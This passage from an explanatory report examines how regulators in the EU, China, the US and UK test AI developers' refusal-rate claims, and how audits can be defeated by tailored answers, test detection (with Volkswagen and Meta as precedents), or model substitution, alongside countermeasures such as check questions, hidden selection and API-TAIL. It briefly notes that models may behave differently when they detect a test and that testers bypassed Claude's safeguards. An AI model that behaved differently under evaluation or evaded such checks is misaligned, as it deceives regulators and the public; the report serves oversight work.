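|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The current standard keeps the 95% and 5% limits. In the 2024 document, the questions to refuse cover discrimination and violations of "core socialist values", a category that ranges from subversion of state power to violence and obscenity. They are not mainly about weapons or crime, so a Chinese refusal rate of 95% may be barely comparable to an American one.

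A sample of 300 is also small for this purpose. To score 95%, a model may answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% would answer 21 on average and pass about one time in ten, so the test is as good at catching such a model as the 1,200-question test in the last section. However, an honest developer whose model refuses exactly 95% would fail more than four times in ten. A larger weakness is that the provider writes the questions and can favour blatant requests.

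The provider then submits its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials test the model with their own questions before the filing is complete. The authorities have not published how many questions they ask, how they grade the answers or what score they require, and most of what outsiders know comes from companies that have been through the process. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials from the Administration's local offices tested models with batches of questions and reviewed training data and safety processes. One company described a team that came to its office and worked in a conference room. The company whose model failed its first round asked its peers for advice before trying again.

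The questions are unpublished, but the provider can see them because its own service receives them, and companies that share them can work out what officials tend to ask. Repeated attempts weaken the test further. If each round were as strict as the 1,200-question test, a 93% model would have a 27% chance of passing at least one of three rounds.

The procedure does cover many services: 302 had completed their filings with the national authority by the end of 2024. After launch, a provider must cooperate with inspections, explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works, and give the authorities the technical support they need. The Measures don't mention weights. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

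### Testing by agreement

American and British testers get access by invitation. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that promised it access to major new models before and after release. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It now appears to be the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, whose staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That raises a concern about independence that the EU's rules for experts wouldn't resolve either, because they cover the experts the Commission appoints but not the Commission itself.

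The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, without legal power to compel access to models. At first the institute had trouble getting access. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not let it test their models before release, despite a political commitment at the Bletchley Park summit five months earlier. The developers faced no penalty for releasing the models anyway.

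When developers do cooperate, they can give testers deep access. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving the British institute non-public details of its safeguards, versions of its models with protections removed, and the internal reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The testers could also switch individual safeguards on and off, which ordinary customers can't do. This helps show whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter. The American centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent and found two new security flaws that together would have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them. Developers have a good reason to invite this sort of testing, because the testers find problems at no charge.

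The two institutes mostly measure dangerous abilities and look for holes in safeguards rather than verify a stated compliance level, but some of their results are relevant to compliance claims. In November 2024 they published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released the model the month before, and neither institute had the power to stop the release. The American testers got around the built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public. This finding is compatible with a high refusal rate on ordinary questions, since the testers were deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards.

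The United States has since added a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the framework to the summer's breaches. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had completed the framework, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would begin to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the rules secret is harder to defend than keeping the test questions secret, because without the rules nobody outside can tell what a model has passed.

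A developer that declines breaks no law, but it may have commercial reasons to agree. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies proposing safety measures to keep receiving federal contracts. This pressure works only on companies that sell to the government or want to.

### How the regimes compare

| | What triggers a test | How deep access can go | Who sees the questions | If the developer refuses |
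|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Insufficient information, or an investigation of systemic risk | Weights, hosting infrastructure and all employee-level access | The Commission can order the provider to disable logging | Fines and, in extreme cases, removal from the market |
| China | Public launch of a service that could influence opinion | The service's answers, test records and explanations of data and algorithm | Officials don't publish them, but the provider's service receives them | No completed filing; possible suspension |
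| US and UK | The developer's agreement | Whatever the developer agrees to, including unreleased models and versions without safeguards | Depends on the agreement | No legal penalty |

As a last resort, EU law allows the Commission to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as a Commission spokesperson said in September (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The more ordinary sanction is a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider risks a fine for withholding access as well as for giving a misleading answer. Without a fine for withholding access, a developer with something to hide could simply keep the Commission out.

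A developer that claims a 95% refusal rate for a model that refuses 93% of the time is most certain to be tested in China, but that test examines the model's answers, and the developer can prepare for it and retake it. The EU could examine the model much more deeply, and a false answer to a formal request is already dangerous for the developer there. Until the AI Office opens an evaluation, though, the developer may reasonably expect that nobody will check the number. The American and British institutes have had more inside access to the leading models than most regulators, but a developer worried about its refusal rate can decline their test or agree to one on a different subject.

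Only the EU has a published rule for hiding the regulator's questions from the developer, but it covers only records and doesn't stop a developer from giving the Commission's account special treatment.

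## Testing through an API when the developer may answer differently

When a regulator announces a test, it often sends its questions through an audit API, which the developer opens specifically for the regulator or its auditor. The developer runs this API, so it knows that every question sent there is part of the test. It could put a stricter filter in front of the audit API, or have staff replace the worst answers before the regulator receives them, without changing the service for customers. An order to disable logging wouldn't prevent either of these. The models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

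A longer test doesn't help. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that a regulator with no other source of information can't detect a manipulation that is good enough to pass. A test that fails every developer is useless, so any useful test has some set of answers that passes. The developer can send those answers, and the regulator has nothing to compare them with. The proof concerns tests for discrimination, such as whether a program accepts women as often as men, but the reasoning applies to any score. In the running example, the developer of a 93% model can return the answers that a 95% model would give. If the regulator asked 120,000 questions instead of 1,200, it would measure the same false 95% more precisely.

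### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car regulators have already faced this problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. The cars met the legal standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the permitted level.

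Volkswagen's software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In a laboratory, a car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. EPA's routine laboratory tests had therefore found nothing wrong.

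The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road instead. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) report results for three diesel cars: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team fitted each car with portable measuring equipment and drove it along set routes representing conditions in California's population centres. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also tested two of the cars in its own laboratory, so their road and laboratory results could be compared directly.

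On the road, one of two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide the standard allowed, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The study was cheap, with an award of about $69,000, roughly a third of what the team had first proposed, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

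The measurements showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, EPA and CARB investigated further, and Volkswagen admitted to the software only in September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation. That was 16 months after the report. Testing three cars is enough to reveal a discrepancy as large as a factor of 15, but a regulator looking for the difference between 93% and 95% needs a much more careful comparison.

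### Meta's searches for scam ads

In 2024 Japanese regulators were worried about scam ads on Meta's platforms Facebook and Instagram, some with fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. According to internal documents, doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of Meta's revenue. Reuters reported on these documents on 31 December 2025, and Carrier Management (2025) republished the report.

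The regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms, to see how many scams came up. Meta employees worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads there. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". One memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the requirement.

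Meta later used the method in other countries, with lists of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that each new search made its systems recheck the resulting ads.

A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. A former Meta fraud investigator called it "regulatory theater". Meta's defence is partly right, since the ads were gone and users were better off without them. But the searches were useful to regulators only as a sample of everything on the platforms, and Meta had cleaned up the sample more thoroughly than the rest. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam ads breaches the EU's Digital Services Act. Meta rejects the finding (ABC News, *EU regulator calls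 on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

A chatbot developer could copy Meta's method by training its model to refuse the requests that regulators tend to send. The model would then refuse those requests for everybody, so a regulator who repeated them from a customer's account would get the same refusals. To detect the problem, the regulator would have to ask new questions. If the developer used Volkswagen's method instead, new questions under the old conditions wouldn't reveal it, and the regulator would have to repeat the test where the developer doesn't expect one.

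### How few answers a developer has to change

On average, the 93% model in the running example gives 84 harmful answers to the regulator's 1,200 questions. Turning 24 of them into refusals would raise the score to 95%, but in the average case the developer needs to change only 12 to pass, because the regulator rejects the claim at 73 or more harmful answers. Tests for discrimination are just as easy to manipulate. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that a developer can hide a difference of one percentage point between two groups of people by changing two answers in a test with 400 questions, split evenly between the groups.

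To catch this, the regulator can mix in check questions, whose unmanipulated answers it already knows. (Some papers call them canaries.) If the answer to any of them has changed, the regulator has found the manipulation. Godinot and colleagues give the detection probability as

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Here n is the number of questions in the test, m is the number of answers the developer alters, k is the number of check questions, and q is the probability that the developer cannot tell a check question from any other. If the developer can spot every check question, q is 0 and the check cannot detect altered answers. The fraction m/n is the chance that the developer has altered the answer to any given question. The exponent appears because the developer must escape detection on all k check questions.

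| Check questions (k) | 24 answers altered, q = 1 | 24 answers altered, q = 0.8 | 12 answers altered, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 55% | 39% |
| 150 | 95% | 91% | 78% |

A handful of check questions therefore gives little protection against a developer that cheats sparingly.

The regulator can do much better by choosing check questions that it knows this model answers when it should refuse. The formula treats all questions as equally likely to be altered, but in a refusal test the developer changes only harmful answers, so a request that the model normally refuses can't expose anything. The developer has to change 24 of about 84 harmful answers, or 29%, so the regulator would catch it about 80% of the time with five of these check questions and about 97% with ten. To find five, the regulator would have to send about 70 harmful requests to the public service.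 It should leave those five out of the score, since it picked them because the model fails on them.

Known failures matter even more when failures are rare. If a model gives 3 harmful answers in 30,000, the developer can make it look perfect by altering only those 3. Checking 50 randomly chosen questions would catch this about one time in 200.

### Questions from ordinary accounts

Querying a model through an ordinary customer account comes closest to testing it under normal use. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers using this approach found that TikTok's official interface for researchers gave different results from its public interface.

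Garcia Bourrée and colleagues turn the comparison into a procedure. The regulator sends its questions through the audit API and calculates the score. It then collects comparable answers from a source that the developer doesn't tailor to the regulator, such as the public interface, and counts the mismatches. The regulator reaches separate verdicts on whether the answers meet the standard and whether the developer manipulated them. Separating the two is useful because a poor model and manipulated answers call for different legal responses.

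The two sources don't have to match perfectly. If mismatches occur at rate e with an honest developer, and a dishonest one alters a share g of the answers, the expected mismatch rate rises from e to g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e. The regulator alleges manipulation only if there are more mismatches than a rate of e would plausibly produce.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a developer that changes its answers to pass an audit, using a program that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The program gave women a positive result at 24% of the rate for men, while the standard required 80%. To pass, the developer had to turn 32% of the women's negative results into positive ones. The public source used for cross-checking didn't record gender, so the regulator guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. By cross-checking 127 of its 750 queries, the regulator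 detected the manipulation 70% of the time. That looks low, since the paper's own formula implies that the mismatch rate would rise from about 6% to about 34%, but either way the second source was useful despite being imperfect.

The regulator must estimate e without the developer's help. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who can influence the estimate can always push it high enough to hide the manipulation. For example, a chatbot developer might say that its customers' app has a memory feature that changes a few percent of the answers. This may well be true, but the regulator should check by measuring the answers with the feature on and off. The developer might also be giving customers a cheaper model, so that its claim about which model they use is false even though the audit answers are genuine.

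If the regulator begins with the audit API, the developer learns the questions and can refuse to answer them for any customer who asks later, so it is better to use the ordinary accounts first. A developer that keeps its customers' conversations could still search them for the audit questions and alter its answers only to those it had not already answered, which lowers q. If the regulator has already asked all 1,200 questions through ordinary accounts, the developer cannot safely alter any of its answers.

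This method depends on the developer not recognising the ordinary accounts. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing internet addresses and imitating normal users. A single account that sends 1,200 harmful requests in an afternoon doesn't look like a normal user, and the developer may suspend it even without suspecting that a regulator is involved. Sixty accounts that each send 20 harmful requests over some weeks, mixed with everyday questions, would attract less attention. The method also can't be used for a model that isn't on sale yet, because there is no public service to compare.

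### Comparing answers that vary by chance

Unlike a census program, which always gives the same output for the same input, a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose a model refuses a particular request nine times out of ten. If the regulator asks it once through the audit API and once through an ordinary account, the two results will differ 18% of the time even if the developer manipulates nothing. A single mismatch therefore doesn't prove manipulation, and the regulator has to compare how often the model refuses through each channel.

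The simplest way to check whether the developer answers the regulator differently is to send one random set of questions through the audit API and another through ordinary accounts, then compare the refusal rates. This takes many questions because both rates contain chance error. To have a 90% chance of distinguishing a 95% refusal rate from a 93% one, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the regulator needs about 2,400 questions in each set.

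Sending the same 1,200 questions through both the audit account and an ordinary account is more efficient. If an honest developer's model switches between answering and refusing on 40 of them, it will refuse about 20 only in the audit and about 20 only for the ordinary account. If a dishonest developer with the same model turns 24 harmful audit answers into refusals, the split becomes roughly 38 to 14. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided towards audit-only refusals less than once in a thousand tests. Most of the mismatches would still have an innocent explanation, but the imbalance would let the regulator catch this developer more than nine times in ten at a 5% false-alarm rate.

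The regulator can also send a few important requests many times each, through both customer and regulator access. If the model answers a request in 14 of 20 attempts for customers but 3 of 20 for the regulator, that difference alone is strong evidence that the developer treats the regulator differently from customers. A regulator that tests hundreds of requests this way has to correct for the number of comparisons.

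### Knowledge that the developer lacks

A regulator without a second source may still know the correct answers to some questions. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The regulator uses the developer's responses both to calculate the fairness score and to count errors. A developer that alters answers to make its program look fair will usually make some of them wrong, so too many errors suggest manipulation.

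The regulator has to keep its data private. If the developer knows the data, it can look for a set of answers that is fair and accurate enough, and the paper proves that it will always find one. The proof assumes that such a set exists, which is reasonable because otherwise the regulator would know the program was unfair before asking anything. A public dataset is therefore a poor basis for this check.

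Private data help a regulator detect doctored answers, but not always enough. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues tested programs that predicted whether people in Minnesota had a job, and others that recognised features in photographs of celebrities. They simulated developers who doctored their audit answers using four established methods for making programs fairer. These developers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then set the permitted number of errors by the accuracy of the best program they had trained, and increased the test from 100 to 5,000 questions. When the task was to recognise whether someone was smiling, the difference that a developer could hide fell to zero. On the other tasks, developers could still hide some of the difference even in the largest tests. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good programs make few errors and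 the regulator can set a strict limit. On harder tasks, even honest programs make more errors, so the limit has to be looser and a dishonest developer can hide more.

This method doesn't transfer directly to the refusal test. The correct response to a harmful request is always a refusal, so a developer that changes an answer to a refusal makes it more correct. A regulator that counted errors would conclude that the manipulated model was better. The regulator needs private knowledge of how this particular model behaves, such as a record of requests it answered for a customer or a journalist last week. The paper treats access to a platform's unmanipulated answers as ideal but unrealistic. Such access is fairly realistic for a chatbot sold to the public, though the records go out of date. After a new release, a refusal of last week's request may only mean that the developer fixed the fault.

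Choosing questions cleverly can't replace private knowledge or fresh questions. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a developer that answers a test honestly and then switches to another model that gives the same answers to the test questions. Repeating those questions wouldn't expose the switch. They prove that if the developer's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing the questions limits the possible deception better than random sampling. The proof covers programs with yes-or-no outputs, but large language models are certainly flexible.

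### Hiding which answers count

The regulator can also let the developer see all the questions and conceal which ones it will use. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol for this:

1. The regulator and the developer agree on a large set of questions, several times as many as the regulator needs.
2. The developer runs its model on all of them and stores the answers. It sends the regulator a digest, a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them.
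3. The regulator picks some of the questions at random and fetches the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.
4. The regulator calculates the score from these answers and compares the check questions among them with the answers it already knows.

The digest lets the regulator verify that the developer hasn't changed any answers since storing them. The developer reveals no more answers than in an ordinary test, which helps to protect its business secrets. The cryptography requires little computation. Godinot and colleagues fetched an entry from a one-gigabyte database in about 0.12 seconds, but they used yes-or-no outputs, and a chatbot's answers take up far more space.

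They tried the protocol on three datasets: records of credit card clients who might default, the COMPAS data on whether criminal defendants reoffend, and HateDay, a hate speech dataset whose posts are meant to represent a single day on Twitter. In each case a simulated developer had a program that gave positive results to one group more often than to another, and it altered answers to hide half of the difference. The regulator used half of the questions that the developer had answered. With 50 check questions, the detection probabilities were:

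| Dataset and characteristic | True difference (percentage points) | Smaller group's share | Detection, ordinary test | Detection, hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 2.8 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, age | 2.7 | 37% | 18% | 33% |
| Credit cards, education | 4.4 | 18% | 15% | 27% |
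| Credit cards, marriage | 0.9 | 46% | 8% | 15% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hidden selection nearly doubled the lower detection rates, but the regulator still had almost no chance of detecting manipulation on HateDay, the most imbalanced dataset. A small group makes manipulation easy because each altered answer shifts that group's average a lot. The developer also had only a tiny difference to hide on HateDay, so it had to change just 26 of 36,450 answers. Godinot and colleagues recommend selecting equal numbers from each group where possible.

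The theory behind these figures is weaker than it first appears. Godinot and colleagues say that the protocol forces a developer to alter many more answers. What they prove is that a developer will pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it alters

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers. Here d is the true difference between the groups, ε is the largest difference the regulator allows, n_min is the size of the smaller group among the selected questions, and N_min is its size in the full set. The square root is a safety margin for the developer, which doesn't know which questions the regulator will pick. This is a sufficient condition for passing. It doesn't rule out that a developer could pass just as reliably with fewer alterations.

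The developer also cannot meet the condition if ε is smaller than the square root, because it would have to reduce the difference to less than zero. Godinot and colleagues say this happened in some of their settings, but by the values they report, it happened in all seven. They therefore assumed that the developer would remove the whole difference, the most it could do, compared with half in the ordinary test. That assumption accounts for the whole gain, because it doubles the share of answers that the developer alters. A developer willing to accept a greater risk of failing would alter fewer answers.

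A calculation for the running example suggests that keeping the selection secret still helps. Suppose the developer must answer 12,000 questions, from which the regulator secretly selects 1,200. In an open test, the developer could alter 12 of 1,200 answers, or 1%, and get just under the limit. With a hidden selection, altering 1% of the 12,000 would give it a roughly even chance of passing, because the regulator might happen to select too many of the remaining harmful answers. To pass about 95% of the time, the developer would have to alter 240 answers, or 2%. The regulator, using fifty randomly chosen check questions, would then catch the developer 64% of the time instead of 39%.

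The developer still knows that all 12,000 questions belong to the test, and it can put a strict filter in front of the whole set. If the filter raised the refusal rate to 99%, it would change 720 answers, and the same 50 check questions would expose the filter about 95% of the time. The protocol depends heavily on good check questions, and it can't make up for a set of questions that doesn't resemble what customers ask. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, in which the model processes encrypted questions that the developer can't read. They regard a fixed set as the practical compromise because encrypted processing requires so much computation.

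### Are black-box results faithful to practice?

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. They contrast this with testing human recruiters, who could hide their prejudices while assessing sample applications.

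A fixed program treats an auditor and a customer the same if both reach it in the same way. But an audit API belongs to a company whose staff have the same motive as the recruiters, and they can change what the program receives or sends back. Similarly, regulators could repeat the laboratory test on Volkswagen's cars as often as they liked and still get the same misleading result. Cen and Alur cite the American car industry, with its outside checks on emissions and fuel economy, as an example for AI to follow.

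The guarantee holds if the developer can't tell the regulator's questions from a customer's, which is roughly the case when the regulator uses ordinary accounts. Cen and Alur's broader case for black-box access doesn't depend on this guarantee. They point out that the same training data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so a regulator has to examine the finished model to learn how it behaves, even if the developer might cheat.

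They also propose treating an audit as a statistical test in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. For an accusation of manipulation, the natural presumption is that the developer is honest. A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable when a regulator rejects a score, but it seems too high here because one honest developer in twenty would be accused of deception. If the regulator lowered the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand, comparing 1,200 questions through both routes would detect the 24 altered answers about half the time. A regulator could use the 5% level to decide whom to investigate and the one-in-a-thousand level to decide whom to formally accuse.

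## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Suppose version 4.2 legitimately passes the regulator's test by refusing 95% of harmful requests. The result means little to customers if the developer sends their requests to another model. In full substitution, the other model answers every request; in partial substitution, it answers only some. If one request in ten goes to a cheaper model that refuses 75% of harmful requests, customers get a refusal rate of 93% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75%). *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that both kinds of substitution can result from misconfiguration or cost control as well as from misrepresentation.

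The clearest evidence of substitution comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without documenting how they get it. On 11 of 24 endpoints (the addresses to which a program sends its requests), the answers did not fit the advertised model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of three resellers. Measured harmfulness ranged from below the official figure to nearly twice that figure. A regulator that tested refusals through such a reseller could easily have measured the wrong model. The study doesn't show that developers substitute models when serving their own customers.

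### Honest variation

A regulator can't rely on checking whether two answers are identical, because an honest developer's answers vary even at temperature zero. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model produced 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. The chips round numbers in a different order depending on how busy the server is, and a tiny difference early in an answer can change every word after it.

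Developers also choose settings that affect the whole service. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. A system prompt changes the tone and content of answers, and penalties for repetition change the vocabulary. Developers often don't document these settings, and they change them in updates.

Compressing (quantizing) the weights is a borderline case. Many providers consider it routine because it often has little effect on quality, but a regulator that tested only the full-precision model has no result for the compressed one customers use. The developer's compliance claim should therefore state the precision of the weights.

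Faults in how a model is served can matter as much as substitution of a different model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its models from choosing the most likely words, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. An identity test might have revealed the bug sooner, even though the correct model was in use.

### Comparing two samples of answers

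Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question of identity into a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. To measure the similarity of two answers, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character or token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the two sets is then

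(average similarity within the API's answers) + (average similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If the models are the same, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from one set do, and the distance is close to zero. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected compressed and watermarked versions of five models with a median power of 77%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.)

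Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

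A failed test doesn't show why the outputs differ. A provider may have compressed the model, added a watermark or implemented a setting incorrectly. The difference can even be trivial. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the similarity test to a Mistral model on Hugging Face. The model failed every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the failure rate dropped to 21%.

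Their own test needs only one answer per prompt from the API, plus 100 from a local copy of the model. It scores each answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens tend to be, then ranks the API's score against the other 100. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so a pile-up of high or low ranks across prompts suggests a different model. The prompts come from real conversations and none repeats, so a provider would find it hard to recognise the test and answer it with the right model.

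Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over substitution rates from zero to 100%. The average was 86% to 90% for hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its rules. It was 39% to 64% for models compressed to 4 bits per weight and only 5% to 13% for 8 bits, so the test mostly missed the milder compression. For a compliance claim, missing the compression matters only if it changes the refusal rate. A regulator that holds the weights can check by compressing them and repeating the refusal test.

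Partial substitution weakens all these tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a model compressed to 8 bits into answers from the original. When the compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the similarity test detected it about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling the compressed model from the original. Asking the model for its name revealed at best its family, not whether it had been compressed, and a one-line system prompt could make it give another company's name.

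### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test designed to detect when a provider answers some requests with a different model, even if the auditor doesn't know the provider's settings. Legitimate settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The test removes the common shift and counts the unlikely answers that remain.

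The auditor first runs every answer through its own copy of the claimed model and calculates a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

The sums run over the tokens in the answer. The surprise of a token, sₜ, is the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model assigns to it. Hₜ is the average surprise at that point under the claimed model, and σₜ² is its variance. An answer with z near 0 is typical of the claimed model, and one with a large positive z is atypical.

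All these quantities depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know, so the auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to almost zero. Without this alignment, the test's power fell to zero in three of the four test conditions, because the alarm threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature at once.

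Finally, the auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and precisions. For each configuration, it finds the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and it uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute model, so the test detects the substitution if roughly a third to a half of those have z above 3.

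Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest endpoints serving Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at every endpoint. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges, plus two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. The table shows how often the test detected a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers, default settings |
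|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, served by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
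| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The detection probability was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the similarity test and the rank test on the same range of honest configurations, neither test detected any 10% substitution by the previous Qwen release or the smaller Gemma model in the short-answer condition.

The 0% result is a serious gap. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer with default settings, the test detected at most 7% of cases, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. This is also one of the more likely substitutions, because a developer that launches version 4.2 still has servers running version 4.1. If the older version refuses less often, customers could get it for months without API-TAIL detecting it.

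The experiments were also somewhat idealised, because Mei and colleagues took the substitutes' answers from real services but generated the rest of each mixed batch on their own machines. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. At the worst of the 26 endpoints, a year of monthly tests would have a 58% chance of at least one. If the regulator acted only after two alarms in a row, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.5% for each pair of tests, but a detection probability of 69% would fall to 48%.

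An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. For a chatbot, the auditor's copy must therefore run with the same system prompt as the public service. A developer may also route requests by subject, so a test made up of cooking and homework questions could miss a substitute model that handles only sensitive requests. The test should include harmful requests, although a two-line refusal is probably weaker evidence of which model wrote it than a full answer.

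### The need for a trusted copy

API-TAIL and the rank test both require the claimed model's weights, because the auditor has to calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer. Anyone can do this for an open model such as Llama or Qwen. Only the developer holds the weights of version 4.2, so the regulator must first obtain them or get supervised access to them.

The similarity test can use a trusted sample of answers instead. Gao and colleagues suggest using answers collected earlier from the same API to check whether the service has changed. Answers from an audit API could also serve as the reference, unless the developer altered them. The test is weak against partial substitution.

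A regulator that has the weights and the developer's cooperation can run a much stricter check. A computer picks words using "random" numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. If the developer discloses the seed, the regulator can rerun a request and should get nearly the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost without error. The regulator would also need the full system prompt and any other hidden text that the model received.

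### A fingerprint of the weights

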